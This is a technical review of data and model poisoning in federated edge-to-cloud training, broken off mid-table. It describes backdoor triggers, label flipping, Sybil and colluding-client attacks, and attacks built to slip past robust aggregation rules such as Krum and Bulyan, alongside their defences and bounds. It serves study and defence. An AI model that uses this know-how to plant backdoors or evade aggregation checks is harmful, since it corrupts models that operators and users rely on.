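# Poisoned Contributions from Small Edge Models in Edge-to-Cloud AI Training

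## How small edge models train a central model, and where poisoning enters

Edge-to-cloud training builds a machine-learning model from data that the model's operator never sees. Phones, sensors or local servers each train a small edge model on data that stay local. They send some product of that training to the operator, who uses it to train a central model, usually a much larger one. Each participant, with its edge model and private data, is called a client. The method is a form of federated learning, in which many parties contribute to one model without handing over their records. Clients avoid sharing sensitive data, but the operator must rely on messages it cannot directly verify. A corrupted client (also called a Byzantine or malicious client) sends false or manipulated contributions, and poisoning is the damage these cause.

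Suppose ten hospitals want a good classifier for chest X-rays. Each has a modest computer and a few thousand labelled scans that it may not share. A university has a large image model but no scans. *Federated CLIP for Resource-Efficient Heterogeneous Medical Image Classification* (Wu and Chaddad, 2025) studies a similar setting, with hospitals as clients, and identifies the main obstacles as differences between the clients' data and the amount of computation required. *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutions with the most valuable specialised data often lack the memory to host the large model. Each hospital therefore trains a small classifier, and the university uses the small classifiers to train its large model. If an intruder controls one hospital's server, the university also trains its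 model on what the intruder sends.

### Averaging parameters

The standard method of federated learning is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A round has three steps. The server sends the current central model to a fraction of the clients. Each of these trains its copy on its own data and returns the new parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The server then averages the copies, giving each client $k$ a weight proportional to its number of training examples $n_k$:

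$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

The shared starting point matters because averaging the parameters of two networks can in general produce an arbitrarily bad one. McMahan and colleagues warned of this, but found that when two copies were trained from the same starting values, their average performed better than either copy. The server weights each client's contribution by $n_k$, its number of records, but cannot see the records to count them, so it normally relies on the number the client reports.

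Averaging works position by position, so every client and the server must use the same architecture, and the weakest device limits the size of the central model. In *Beyond Model Scale Limits*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use devices that run networks of 12,840 parameters and a cloud server that trains one of 10.66 million, about 830 times as many (own arithmetic). When they ran four averaging-type methods with the tiny network on both the devices and the server, cloud accuracy on photographs of house numbers averaged between 20 and 27 percent, against 81 percent for their own design with the larger cloud model. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of a larger model, because five of the twelve averaging runs ended at exactly 19.59 percent, which suggests that those networks had collapsed into giving one class for every image.

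Clients can shrink their uploads to megabytes by training only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the rest of the model stays frozen. LoRA is the most common kind. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, every client must still load the complete base model to train the adapter. For Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model by current standards, this takes over 13 GB of graphics memory.

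### Teaching by prediction

Distillation removes the need for a common architecture. One model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of one or more others, the teachers. A classifier computes logits, which are raw scores with no upper limit, one per class. The softmax function then turns these into a soft prediction, a list of probabilities that sums to one. A hospital's edge model might output 70 percent pneumonia, 25 percent heart failure and 5 percent healthy for a given scan. The student learns to match the whole list, so it also picks up which diagnoses look alike. Teacher and student need to share only the classes and the inputs. Those inputs form the public set, which the server and all clients can use.

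Ye, An and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Larger Model via One-Shot Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Client Models*, describe a design called FedOL that needs a single round of this:

1. Ten clients train small image classifiers (ResNet11 or ResNet20) on their private shares of CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes.
2. Each client runs its edge model on the same 5,000 unlabelled public photographs and sends the predictions to the server. Its work ends there.
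3. The server combines the ten predictions for each photograph.
4. The server trains a larger network, ResNet56, to match the combined predictions.

In the simplest version of steps 3 and 4, the server averages the clients' logits $z_k(x)$ with weights $\mu_k$ and adjusts its own logits $z_s(x)$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(\textstyle\sum_k \mu_k z_k(x)\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(z_s(x)\big)\Big)$$

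where $\sigma$ is the softmax function and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. FedOL instead compares the central model with each client separately and weights the comparisons by confidence. The weight of client $k$ on input $x$ is proportional to $e^{-H_k(x)}$, where the entropy $H_k(x)$ is zero for a fully certain prediction and about 4.6 for an even spread over 100 classes. The server also builds provisional labels by vote. It begins with the most confident tenth of each model's predictions and admits more in later passes.

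Weighting by confidence makes sense for honest clients, since an edge model tends to be more certain about the kinds of image it has trained on. But a corrupted client can exploit the weights, because its confidence is part of the message it sends. If nine honest clients have an entropy of 2 on a photograph and a tenth sends a false prediction with entropy 0, the tenth gets 45 percent of the weight instead of the 10 percent it would get under equal weighting (own arithmetic from the formula). Ye and colleagues tested no corrupted clients, so how much harm this does in training is unknown. With honest clients that each held only 20 or 30 of the 100 classes, the central model reached 33.5 and 35.8 percent accuracy, respectively.

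Sharing predictions also takes less data than sharing parameters. Ye and colleagues put the upload at 0.38 MB per client, against 65.14 MB for the parameters of their ResNet20. Their calculation assumes 10 classes, but CIFAR-100 has 100, so the true figure should be nearer 3.8 MB, about a seventeenth of the parameter upload.

### Two designs that mix carriers

Many current systems combine averaging with distillation. *EFFEKT* (Caligiuri, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) uses MobileNetV3-small, a network built for phones, as the edge model and DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, on the server. Before federated training starts, the server aligns the two models' internal features so that the same classifier head (the last layer, which turns features into class scores) works on both. In each round, ten of the 100 clients train only the head on their private images and upload it. The server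 then passes public images through both networks, attaches each client's head to both, and trains a LoRA adapter on the large model until the two outputs agree. It then averages the heads by FedAvg, realigns the networks and sends the result to the next ten clients.

On a test of recognising car models, the central model reached 43.0 percent accuracy, compared with 14.0 percent for FedAvg using the same pretrained networks. A run in which one client held all the private data reached 43.2 percent. On that test, then, the method transferred nearly everything the clients had learned, and it presumably transfers false knowledge as readily. A poisoned head enters training both through its own term in the distillation loss and through the average sent to the next clients. Caligiuri and colleagues ran no experiment with corrupted clients that would show which route matters more.

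FedEEC, designed by Wu and colleagues, arranges devices, edge servers and a cloud server in three tiers, with larger models in each higher tier. It uses no public dataset. Each device compresses its private images into embeddings, which are short lists of numbers, and sends them up once with their labels. Every node decodes the embeddings into blurred synthetic images, and neighbouring nodes then repeatedly exchange logits on these images.

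FedEEC also includes a correction step. When a node's model ranks a wrong class above the labelled one, the node replaces the probability of the labelled class with the average from recent correct cases, and rescales the rest before sending. This repairs unintentional errors, but the sender runs the correction itself, on labels that clients supplied, so a malicious node could skip it or use false labels. An attacker could also take over an edge server. In the largest experiment, 500 devices shared 20 edge servers, so taking over one server would give the attacker control of the logits that the cloud receives for 25 devices.

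### What travels, and what the server can see

Zhu and colleagues sort federated designs by their "knowledge carrier", the form in which knowledge travels from client to server. Atapour, Seyedmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ECLIPSE*, make a similar comparison and add that any carrier needs a reference space, some common frame in which the server can line up one client's contribution with another's. For FedAvg that frame is the shared list of parameters, and for FedOL it is the public set. ECLIPSE itself has clients send only embeddings, which they train to match class anchors supplied by the server. The carriers differ in ways that bear directly on poisoning:

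| Carrier | What the client sends | Size, with an example | Values bounded? | Same architecture needed? | What the server can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | All weights of its copy of the model | Large: 65.14 MB in Ye and colleagues' comparison | No | Yes | The weights, and the model's outputs on any test input |
| Soft predictions | Class probabilities for each public input | Small: about 3.8 MB for 5,000 images and 100 classes | Yes, each between 0 and 1 | No, only the same classes | Outputs on the public set, nothing else |
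| Logits | Raw class scores for each shared input | As for soft predictions | No | No, only the same classes | Outputs on the shared inputs |
| Internal features | Embeddings, or one average vector per class | Depends on vector length and number | Only if the server normalises them | No, but a common feature space | The vectors, and whatever a decoder makes of them |
| Adapter | Small added matrices such as LoRA | Megabytes | No | Yes, the same base model on every client | The adapter's effect on the base model, on any input |
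| Whole small model, or its head | A complete edge model, or its last layer | 3.7 MB for a head in EFFEKT | No | No for a whole model; a head needs matching features | The model's outputs on any input |

The carrier that most limits a corrupted client's influence also gives the server the least information about that client. Because probabilities are bounded, one client among ten with equal weights can move an average probability by at most 0.1, whatever it sends. Parameters and logits have no such limit, so a client can shift their average by 1 by shifting its own value by 10. However, as the last column shows, a server that holds a whole edge model can probe it with inputs of its own choosing, while a server that holds only predictions cannot see how the model behaves on other inputs.

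### What an attacker can do

A corrupted client can introduce falsehoods at two points, one of which is its own training data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an experiment with ten clients, the corrupted ones relabel every circle in their data as a donut and leave the images unchanged. They then follow the protocol exactly, and the classifier heads they upload carry the false knowledge. In the *PCDM* (2026) attack, the client generates a poisoned data set once, before training begins. In every round, it starts from the central model it has just received and retrains on that data set, so its next upload renews any poison that honest clients may have diluted.

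The other point where poisoning can enter is the message a client sends to the central model. *FedGuard* (2025) lists several attacks on parameters: reversing the sign of every value in an update, substituting random values, flipping bits, adding a little noise, or shrinking the parameters to evade robust aggregation. Direct falsification is at least as powerful as poisoned data, since an attacker who can write any message can also write the one that poisoned training would have produced. It is easier still when clients send predictions, because a client can make them up without training a model. Poisoned data remain a serious threat because they require less access. For example, someone who can alter labels in a hospital's archive needs no control over the training software.

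Attackers also differ in aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers the central model's general accuracy. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To plant one, the corrupted clients in *Federated Art Chase* take a random fifth of their training samples from classes other than donut, turn a fixed pattern of 32 corner pixels white, and label the results as donuts. If the backdoor works, the central model classifies ordinary drawings correctly and marked ones as donuts, so a routine accuracy test does not detect it. Relabelling all circles falls between the two aims because it reduces accuracy on one class for every user.

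An attack depends on the number of corrupted clients, usually given as a fraction α of the total, and on whether they coordinate. Colluding clients can send matching false contributions that reinforce one another. One attacker can also pose as many clients, which is called a Sybil attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists Sybil attacks among the threats. *XFED* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on robustly aggregated classifiers that works without collusion.

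The attacker's knowledge depends partly on the training design. Under FedAvg, a client receives the central model repeatedly and can see the effect of its last upload. In FedOL, it receives nothing back and has only one attempt, but it holds the entire public set, so it knows exactly which inputs its answers will influence. The one-shot design also prevents the server from building up a history of each client's behaviour. Researchers often assume the attacker knows more than this, such as the aggregation rule or the honest contributions, because a defence that works against a well-informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

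Most defences assume that honest clients form a majority, because a server with no trusted data can only compare contributions with each other. If 60 percent of clients agree on a falsehood, the honest 40 percent look like the outliers, and no rule that treats all clients alike can distinguish this case from one in which the 60 percent are honest. *FedGuard*, according to its title, is meant for a malicious majority. Any such defence needs evidence besides the clients' agreement.

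An honest majority of clients overall does not guarantee an honest majority in every round. EFFEKT uses 100 clients and picks ten at random in each of 500 rounds. If 30 of the 100 were corrupted, they would hold six or more of the ten places in about 4 percent of rounds, or about 19 rounds in all (own arithmetic).

### What the server loses without the data

If an operator had all ten hospitals' scans in one place, it could look for duplicates, trace a strange prediction back to the images behind it, or have a radiologist check a sample of labels. Under edge-to-cloud training, it can't do any of this or even confirm that the scans exist. Some systems also hide each hospital's contribution through secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the contributions to the server.

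The most serious loss is the ability to tell a corrupted client from an honest one with unusual data. A hospital that specialises in a rare lung disease will send unusual predictions, and so will a corrupted hospital. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that differences between honest clients, known as heterogeneity, make poisoning easier because attackers can exploit the skew. Small-to-large designs add heterogeneity by letting clients run different architectures, and their designers have so far focused mostly on problems other than poisoning. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, assume that every participant follows the protocol faithfully and at most tries to spy on the others, which rules out poisoning.

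Anyone who wants to run such a system with clients they do not fully trust needs to know how much a few corrupted clients can change the central model through each carrier. They also need to know whether the known defences built for averaged parameters, such as Krum and the median, still work when clients send predictions, adapters or whole small models instead.

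## Robust aggregation as built for model parameters

Suppose five clients each send the server one number, and the server averages them. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which sum to 4.0. The fifth can make the average −3 by sending −19, because (4 − 19)/5 = −3. If the server takes the median instead, it gets 1.0, the same as without the attack.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against every weighted average. If the server gives client $k$ the weight $\lambda_k$, a corrupted client $n$ that wants the result to be $U$ sends

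$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{k<n} \lambda_k V_k\Big)$$

Federated averaging is a weighted average, so one corrupted client among thousands can ruin it. Suppose five clients have equal weights and the other four send values that sum to 4. The corrupted client can make the average −3 by sending 5 × (−3) − 4 = −19. A client with a smaller weight has to send a value larger in magnitude. The client needs to know what the others sent to hit a target exactly, but not to ruin the average.

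Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule meant to stay accurate when some contributions are false. Four rules from 2017 and 2018 are still the usual baselines: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Each takes $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers, one vector per client, and returns one vector of the same length. The numbers can be the client's trained parameters or the gradient, meaning the change the client proposes. Each rule has a breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted vectors at which its guarantee ends.

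### Four rules

The median and the trimmed mean treat each position in the vector separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the $n$ client values for each of the $d$ parameters. The result is usually a vector that no client sent. To compute the trimmed mean, the server discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each position and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.93. The server has to choose the share in advance, and that share must be at least as large as the corrupted fraction.

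Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, compares whole vectors:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector it adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances, where $f$ is the number of corrupted clients it wants to tolerate. The sum is that vector's score.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score and throws the others away.

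With five clients and $f = 1$, each client's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. A client that sent 1.0 scores 0.04, and the client that sent −19 scores about 792.

The server ignores the more distant vectors because counting them would let two corrupted clients work together. One could send a distant vector that drags the centre of all the vectors towards it, and the other could send that displaced centre and be selected. Krum can still pick a corrupted vector, but only one whose score is no higher than any honest vector's. An honest vector leaves $f+1$ others out of its score, and at most $f$ of those are corrupted, so at least one is honest and lies at least as far away as every neighbour it counts. No distance in its score therefore exceeds its distance to that honest vector, which limits how far out a selected corrupted vector can be. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several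 of the lowest-scoring vectors instead of keeping one.

El Mhamdi and colleagues found a weakness in Krum in 2018. As *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) recounts, an attacker can copy the average honest vector in every position except one and put a very large value there. Honest vectors differ slightly from one another in every position, and these differences add up to a large distance. With a million parameters and a standard deviation of σ in each, the false vector can be off by about 1,000σ in its one bad position and still be no farther from the honest clients than they are from one another (own arithmetic).

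Bulyan was designed to counter this attack. In the version *FedGraM* (2025) describes, the server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n-2f$ vectors. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it. The second step removes the single huge value that gets through the first. However, with 100 clients and $f = 20$, each parameter of the result is an average of only 20 of the 100 values the clients sent.

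| Rule | Output | Condition for the guarantee | Corrupted clients tolerated among ten (own arithmetic) | Server's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all vectors | No corrupted client | 0 | $O(nd)$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | Middle value in each position | $f < n/2$ | 4 | $O(nd\log n)$ |
| Trimmed mean | Average of the middle values in each position | $f$ no larger than the number trimmed at each end | 4 | $O(nd)$ |
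| Krum | One client's vector | $2f+2 < n$ | 3 | $O(n^2(d+\log n))$ |
| Bulyan | Average of values near the median of selected vectors | $n \geq 4f+3$ | 1 | $O(n^2 d)$ |

The $n^2$ in the last two rows comes from comparing every pair of clients. A hundred clients make 4,950 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) focused on Krum in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* partly because they thought Bulyan, which runs Krum many times per round, could not scale.

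### Why the number of parameters matters

Some damage is unavoidable even in a small model. Yin and colleagues showed that for well-behaved (strongly convex) training problems, with $n$ clients holding $s$ examples each and a corrupted fraction α, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

The first term is the error caused by attackers, and only more data per client reduces it. The second is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as clients join. If 10 percent of clients are corrupted, the two terms are equal at 100 clients, and beyond that extra clients help less and less (this is my own arithmetic and ignores constants). The median and the trimmed mean come close to this limit under certain conditions, which for the median include having enough data per client.

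That formula leaves out $d$, the number of parameters, which Chang and colleagues include in a table of error rates. If σ is the spread of honest values in one position and α is the corrupted fraction (their ε), the error is $O(\sigma\alpha\sqrt{d})$ for the median, $O(\sigma n\sqrt{d})$ for Krum and $O(\sigma\sqrt{d})$ for Bulyan. The mean's error is unbounded. Squared errors add up across positions, so a rule that can be wrong by $e$ in each of $d$ positions can be wrong by $e\sqrt{d}$ overall. The bound grows about 29-fold from Wu and colleagues' device network to their much larger cloud network, for the same σ (own arithmetic).

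A larger error bound does no harm by itself if the gradient is also longer. What counts is the ratio between the two, and Krum's original guarantee states it explicitly:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest client's vector from it, and η is a factor that depends on the number of clients and how many are corrupted. With ten clients of which two are corrupted, η is 6, so the true gradient must be more than six times as long as that typical distance. With 100 clients and 20 corrupted, η is about 36 (own arithmetic from the formula). This condition is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as training approaches a minimum, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that clients can reduce σ by averaging over more examples per step. But σ falls only with the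 square root of the number of examples, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters would need a hundred times as many examples per step, if σ and the gradient's length otherwise stayed the same.

The later *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly altered Krum that tolerates any $f < n/2$, with a robustness coefficient of $6\,(1 + f/(n-2f))$. At 20 percent corruption this is 8, however many clients or parameters there are. The factor $n$ in Chang and colleagues' entry for Krum therefore probably comes more from the early proof than from the rule itself. The dependence on $d$ remains, because the coefficient multiplies the honest clients' total squared spread, which grows with every added parameter. Bulyan's apparent advantage over Krum is also uncertain, because *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) assigns the two rules the same constant.

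*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) writes out the terms that Yin and colleagues had omitted for the position-by-position rules. The attackers' term grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for the median and with $d$ for the trimmed mean, and the paper recommends both mainly for low dimensions. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) proposes a method intended to avoid this dependence on $d$. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) still lists very high dimension as a limitation of the whole field, citing proven lower bounds.

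All of these are worst-case bounds that omit constant factors. Fang and colleagues point out that this notation treats errors of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $100/\sqrt{n}$ as the same, so a model can satisfy its guarantee and still be useless.

### Small changes that agree with one another

The −19 in the opening example is easy to deal with because it is so far from the other values. An attacker who knows that the server uses a robust rule will send something less conspicuous, and loses very little by doing so.

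Suppose 20 of 100 clients are corrupted, and the honest values for one parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If all 20 send an enormous negative number, the median drops by about 0.32σ (own arithmetic, as are the other figures in this example). It drops by the same amount if they send a value just below the new median, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side. If they instead send a value one standard deviation below the honest mean, about 13 of the 80 honest values are even lower. A trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end will therefore drop those 13 and only seven of the false ones.

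Krum compares whole vectors, but it can still select a false one because honest vectors with many parameters are far apart. Each client deviates in its own random way in every position, so the squared distance between two honest vectors is around $2d\sigma^2$. If a false vector is placed at the honest average and then shifted by $z\sigma$ in every position, its squared distance from each honest vector is only about $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. If the 20 corrupted clients send identical copies, the copies are also at distance zero from one another. Assuming independent positions, Krum will select one of the copies for any shift up to about 1.3σ.

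A shift of this size would hardly matter in one parameter, but it does damage when the attackers make it in all of them, in a direction they chose together. Their shifts accumulate, while honest clients' deviations point in different directions and largely cancel across clients and rounds.

*A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, turned this idea into an attack. The corrupted clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, then all send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation. The paper treats Bulyan as the best defence of its time, but Bulyan's two steps don't stop the attack, because the shifted vector looks ordinary both as a whole and in each position.

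Fang and colleagues instead designed attacks for particular aggregation rules. In each round, the attacker works out which way the central model would move without interference, then looks for false vectors that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction. Against Krum, one corrupted client sends the vector the attacker wants Krum to select, and the others send vectors close to it to keep its score low. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this raised the error of a Krum-trained network from 11 to 75 percent. Corrupted clients that only altered their training data had limited success against the same rules. The attack on Krum also transfers to Bulyan, which is built on Krum.

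### How the rules fare in 2026

Two recent papers tested these rules against current attacks. Both study ordinary federated learning, in which every client trains a copy of the server's network, so they do not test transfer from small models to a larger one.

In *XFED*, each corrupted client trains honestly on its own, then moves its result in the direction opposite to its honest update. It uses the changes in the central model over recent rounds to judge how far it can safely go. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this attack removed when 20 percent of clients were corrupted. The Purchase-100 data set contains shopping records in 100 classes, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs in 10 classes.

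| Rule | MNIST, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 50 clients | Purchase-100, 100 clients | Purchase-100, 100 drawn each round from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (FedAvg) | 81.4 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 17.5 | 40.2 |

The robust rules clearly help, since the plain mean left the CIFAR-10 model no better than guessing. But accuracy under Multi-Krum still fell from 82 to 60 percent, a poor result for a rule whose guarantee covers nearly half the clients. The results in the last column are worse still. When the server draws 100 clients at random from a population that is 20 percent corrupted, it gets more than 20 corrupted clients in about 44 percent of rounds (own arithmetic). In those rounds, a rule set to tolerate at most 20 would be outside its guarantee.

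These results also qualify the argument about parameter count. One of the six data sets in *XFED* contains smartphone motion readings from 30 people, and its model is a logistic regression with about 3,400 parameters. The MNIST network has about 532,000 (calculated here from the layer sizes). The losses were similar: 12.2 points for both under the median, 15.5 and 15.2 under the trimmed mean, and 10.5 and 12.5 under Multi-Krum. This is not a controlled comparison, because the data and the number of clients also differ and the motion readings vary naturally from person to person. But it suggests that reducing the parameter count alone will not make these rules safe.

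*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used fewer clients and a test that was harder in one respect, because corrupted clients could send honest gradients in some rounds and false ones in others. Its CIFAR-10 experiment had 20 clients training ResNet-18, a standard image network, so 10 percent corruption means two clients. The Min-Max attack in the table pushes false gradients as far as it can while staying within the largest distance between honest gradients.

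| Rule | Accuracy without attack | 10% corrupted, "little is enough" | 10% corrupted, Min-Max | 60% corrupted, "little is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 16.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 16.7 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 |

With two corrupted clients out of 20, the median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than no defence, although that share is far below either rule's breakdown point. On MNIST, the same attacks did little harm under any rule, and accuracy stayed above 96 percent, so a defence that looks sound on an easy task may fail on a harder one.

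Krum performed well here, which is surprising because it should readily select identical shifted vectors. Perhaps two clients are too few to exploit that weakness, or the shifts in these attacks were too small or too large. In *XFED*, Multi-Krum lost 22 points on CIFAR-10 under "little is enough", with 20 percent of clients corrupted and a different network. Krum's rank among the rules therefore depends a good deal on the attack, and Fang and colleagues' result shows the effect of an attack aimed specifically at Krum.

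Even with no attacker present (first column), the median lost 20 points and Krum almost nine, because both discard most of what honest clients learned. On a news-recommendation task with 50 clients, Krum scored 52.9 and the median 54.1 on a measure where guessing gives 50, compared with 65.2 for the mean. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that these two rules do more harm than good.

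EnCAgg is Zhang and colleagues' own method. The server projects all gradients onto the two directions in which they vary most, groups the points by density, and keeps the group that best matches a few clients already known to be honest. These known clients let the method work even when most clients are corrupted. FLGuardian, a clustering rule that has no such references, kept 80.4 percent accuracy under the "little is enough" attack when 10 percent of clients were corrupted, but fell to 16.6 percent when 60 percent were. FLTrust, the only defence that held throughout in *XFED*, also had trusted data on the server. Neither paper tested Bulyan, so how well it resists current attacks is less clear than for the other three.

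### What the rules take for granted

Like averaging, all four rules match the clients' vectors position by position, so they cannot combine the different architectures that FedOL allows. Even two edge models with the same architecture may not be comparable if they started from different random values. They can compute almost the same function with their internal units in a different order, and the distance Krum calculates between them would be large. Predictions on a public set have the same shape for every model, which is why Chang and colleagues applied robust aggregation to predictions instead of parameters.

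In EFFEKT, the server could replace the average of the uploaded heads with a median, but a poisoned head would still reach the large model through the distillation loss.

The rules also need honest vectors to lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that honest clients draw their gradients independently from a single distribution. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) write that many robust methods assume honest updates resemble each other and false ones stand out. They note that protection weakens considerably when clients hold different kinds of data. Mixed architectures will probably weaken it further.

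The server must also see each client's message. Secure aggregation hides these messages, so the server can still compute their mean but cannot apply any of the four robust rules. A hierarchy can have a similar effect. In FedEEC, a rule running in the cloud could reject an edge server but could not single out a device behind it.

Finally, robust aggregation needs enough clients. Krum needs at least five to tolerate one corrupted client, and Bulyan needs at least seven. The ten hospitals could use Bulyan against one corrupted client but not two.

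## How far corrupted predictions can move the central model

A client that sends predictions can affect the central model only by shifting the averaged predictions on which the server trains. With ten equally weighted hospitals, an intruder at one of them can shift each averaged probability by at most 0.1.

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) works out how much harm this still allows. It studies a simple design called FedDistill. In each round, the server sends out the central model, and the clients train it on their private data and return soft predictions for an unlabelled public set. The server averages these predictions and uses them as labels to train on the public set. It starts this training from new random weights each round, because otherwise the poor predictions of the early rounds kept the central model from reaching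 high accuracy. Clients and server use the same architecture, so the experiments do not test whether small models can poison a larger one. The algebra is more general, because the clients' architectures affect the server only through their predictions.

### From a false prediction to a false gradient

For one public input, let $Y_H$ be the mean prediction of the honest clients and $Y_B$ the mean prediction of the corrupted ones. The server trains towards

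$$\bar{Y} = \alpha Y_B + (1-\alpha)\,Y_H$$

although it would prefer to train towards $Y_H$. The error in its target is therefore $\bar{Y} - Y_H = \alpha\,(Y_B - Y_H)$.

Because both means are lists of probabilities, they are farthest apart when each puts all its probability on a different class, as in (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The distance between them is then $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, so the target can be wrong by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$, however many classes there are.

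The next step is to see what a wrong target does to training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for one input is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = J^{\top}\,(h - Y)$$

where $h$ is the central model's current prediction and $Y$ is the target. $J$, the Jacobian, lists how fast each of the model's logits changes with each of its parameters. If we subtract the gradient for the honest target from the gradient for the actual one, $h$ cancels and only the difference between the targets remains:

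$$\big\lVert \nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w,\bar{Y}) - \nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w,Y_H) \big\rVert \;\le\; C\alpha\,\lVert Y_H - Y_B\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,C\alpha$$

$C$ is the norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can multiply the size of an error in the target. It depends on the central model's current parameters and the public inputs, so clients cannot change it with what they send in that round. One corrupted client in twenty can therefore shift the gradient by at most $0.07C$, and nine in twenty by at most $0.64C$ (own arithmetic), whereas federated averaging sets no such limit.

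Roux and colleagues also show what this means for a whole training run. If the honest loss $F$ is smooth with constant $L$, then $T$ steps of gradient descent from $w_0$ reach a point where the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

$$\frac{2L\,F(w_0)}{T} + 2\alpha^2C^2$$

The first term shrinks as the server trains longer. The second term comes from the attackers, and no amount of training removes it. For the same $C$, it is 81 times as large when nine of twenty clients are corrupted as when one of twenty is (own arithmetic).

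Roux and colleagues' theorem shows only that the honest gradient is small where training stops, which is weaker than their claim that the server still converges to the neighbourhood of the solution it would have reached with honest clients. In a neural network, a small gradient does not guarantee good accuracy, or parameters close to those of an honest run. They also give no value for $C$, which may well be larger for a larger central model because the Jacobian has a column for every parameter. The dependence on model size that weakens the rules for parameters could then return. As with Krum, the error matters most late in training.

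The bound also applies only to the target of a single round. In the next round, the honest clients start from a central model that the attack has already affected, so $Y_H$ itself may be worse. A one-shot design such as FedOL avoids this.

Roux and colleagues first compared sending parameters (FedAvg) with sending predictions (FedDistill) under crude attacks. Twenty clients shared CINIC-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and trained ResNet-18. Against FedAvg, the corrupted clients sent random noise instead of their parameters, and accuracy collapsed when two clients were corrupted (α = 0.1). Against FedDistill, the corrupted clients agreed on a random class for each image and gave it probability 1. With nine corrupted clients, accuracy fell only from 80.2 to 76.9 percent.

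That is a large difference, but the comparison makes prediction sharing look more robust than it is. A plain average of parameters cannot withstand noise of unlimited size, whereas random labels are a weak way for corrupted clients to attack. The false labels follow no pattern from one image to the next, so the central model can learn little from them.

### When a label flips

The gradient bound does not tell an operator which labels are at risk. For that, a simpler calculation helps. Say the honest clients' mean gives the right class a probability $m$ higher than some other class. If all corrupted clients put probability 1 on that other class, the right class leads in the overall mean by

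$$(1-\alpha)\,m - \alpha$$

This turns negative, and the label flips, when

$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

For $m = 0.5$, the attackers need more than a third of the clients. For $m = 0.05$, they need just under 5 percent, so one client in twenty is enough. If 19 honest clients give one class 40 percent on average and another 35 percent, a single false vote for the second class changes the means to 38 and 38.25 percent. The attackers need half of all clients only when the honest clients agree with complete certainty ($m = 1$).

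Turned round, the formula gives the honest lead below which a label can flip (own arithmetic):

| Corrupted clients | α | Label can flip if the honest lead is below |
|---|---|---|
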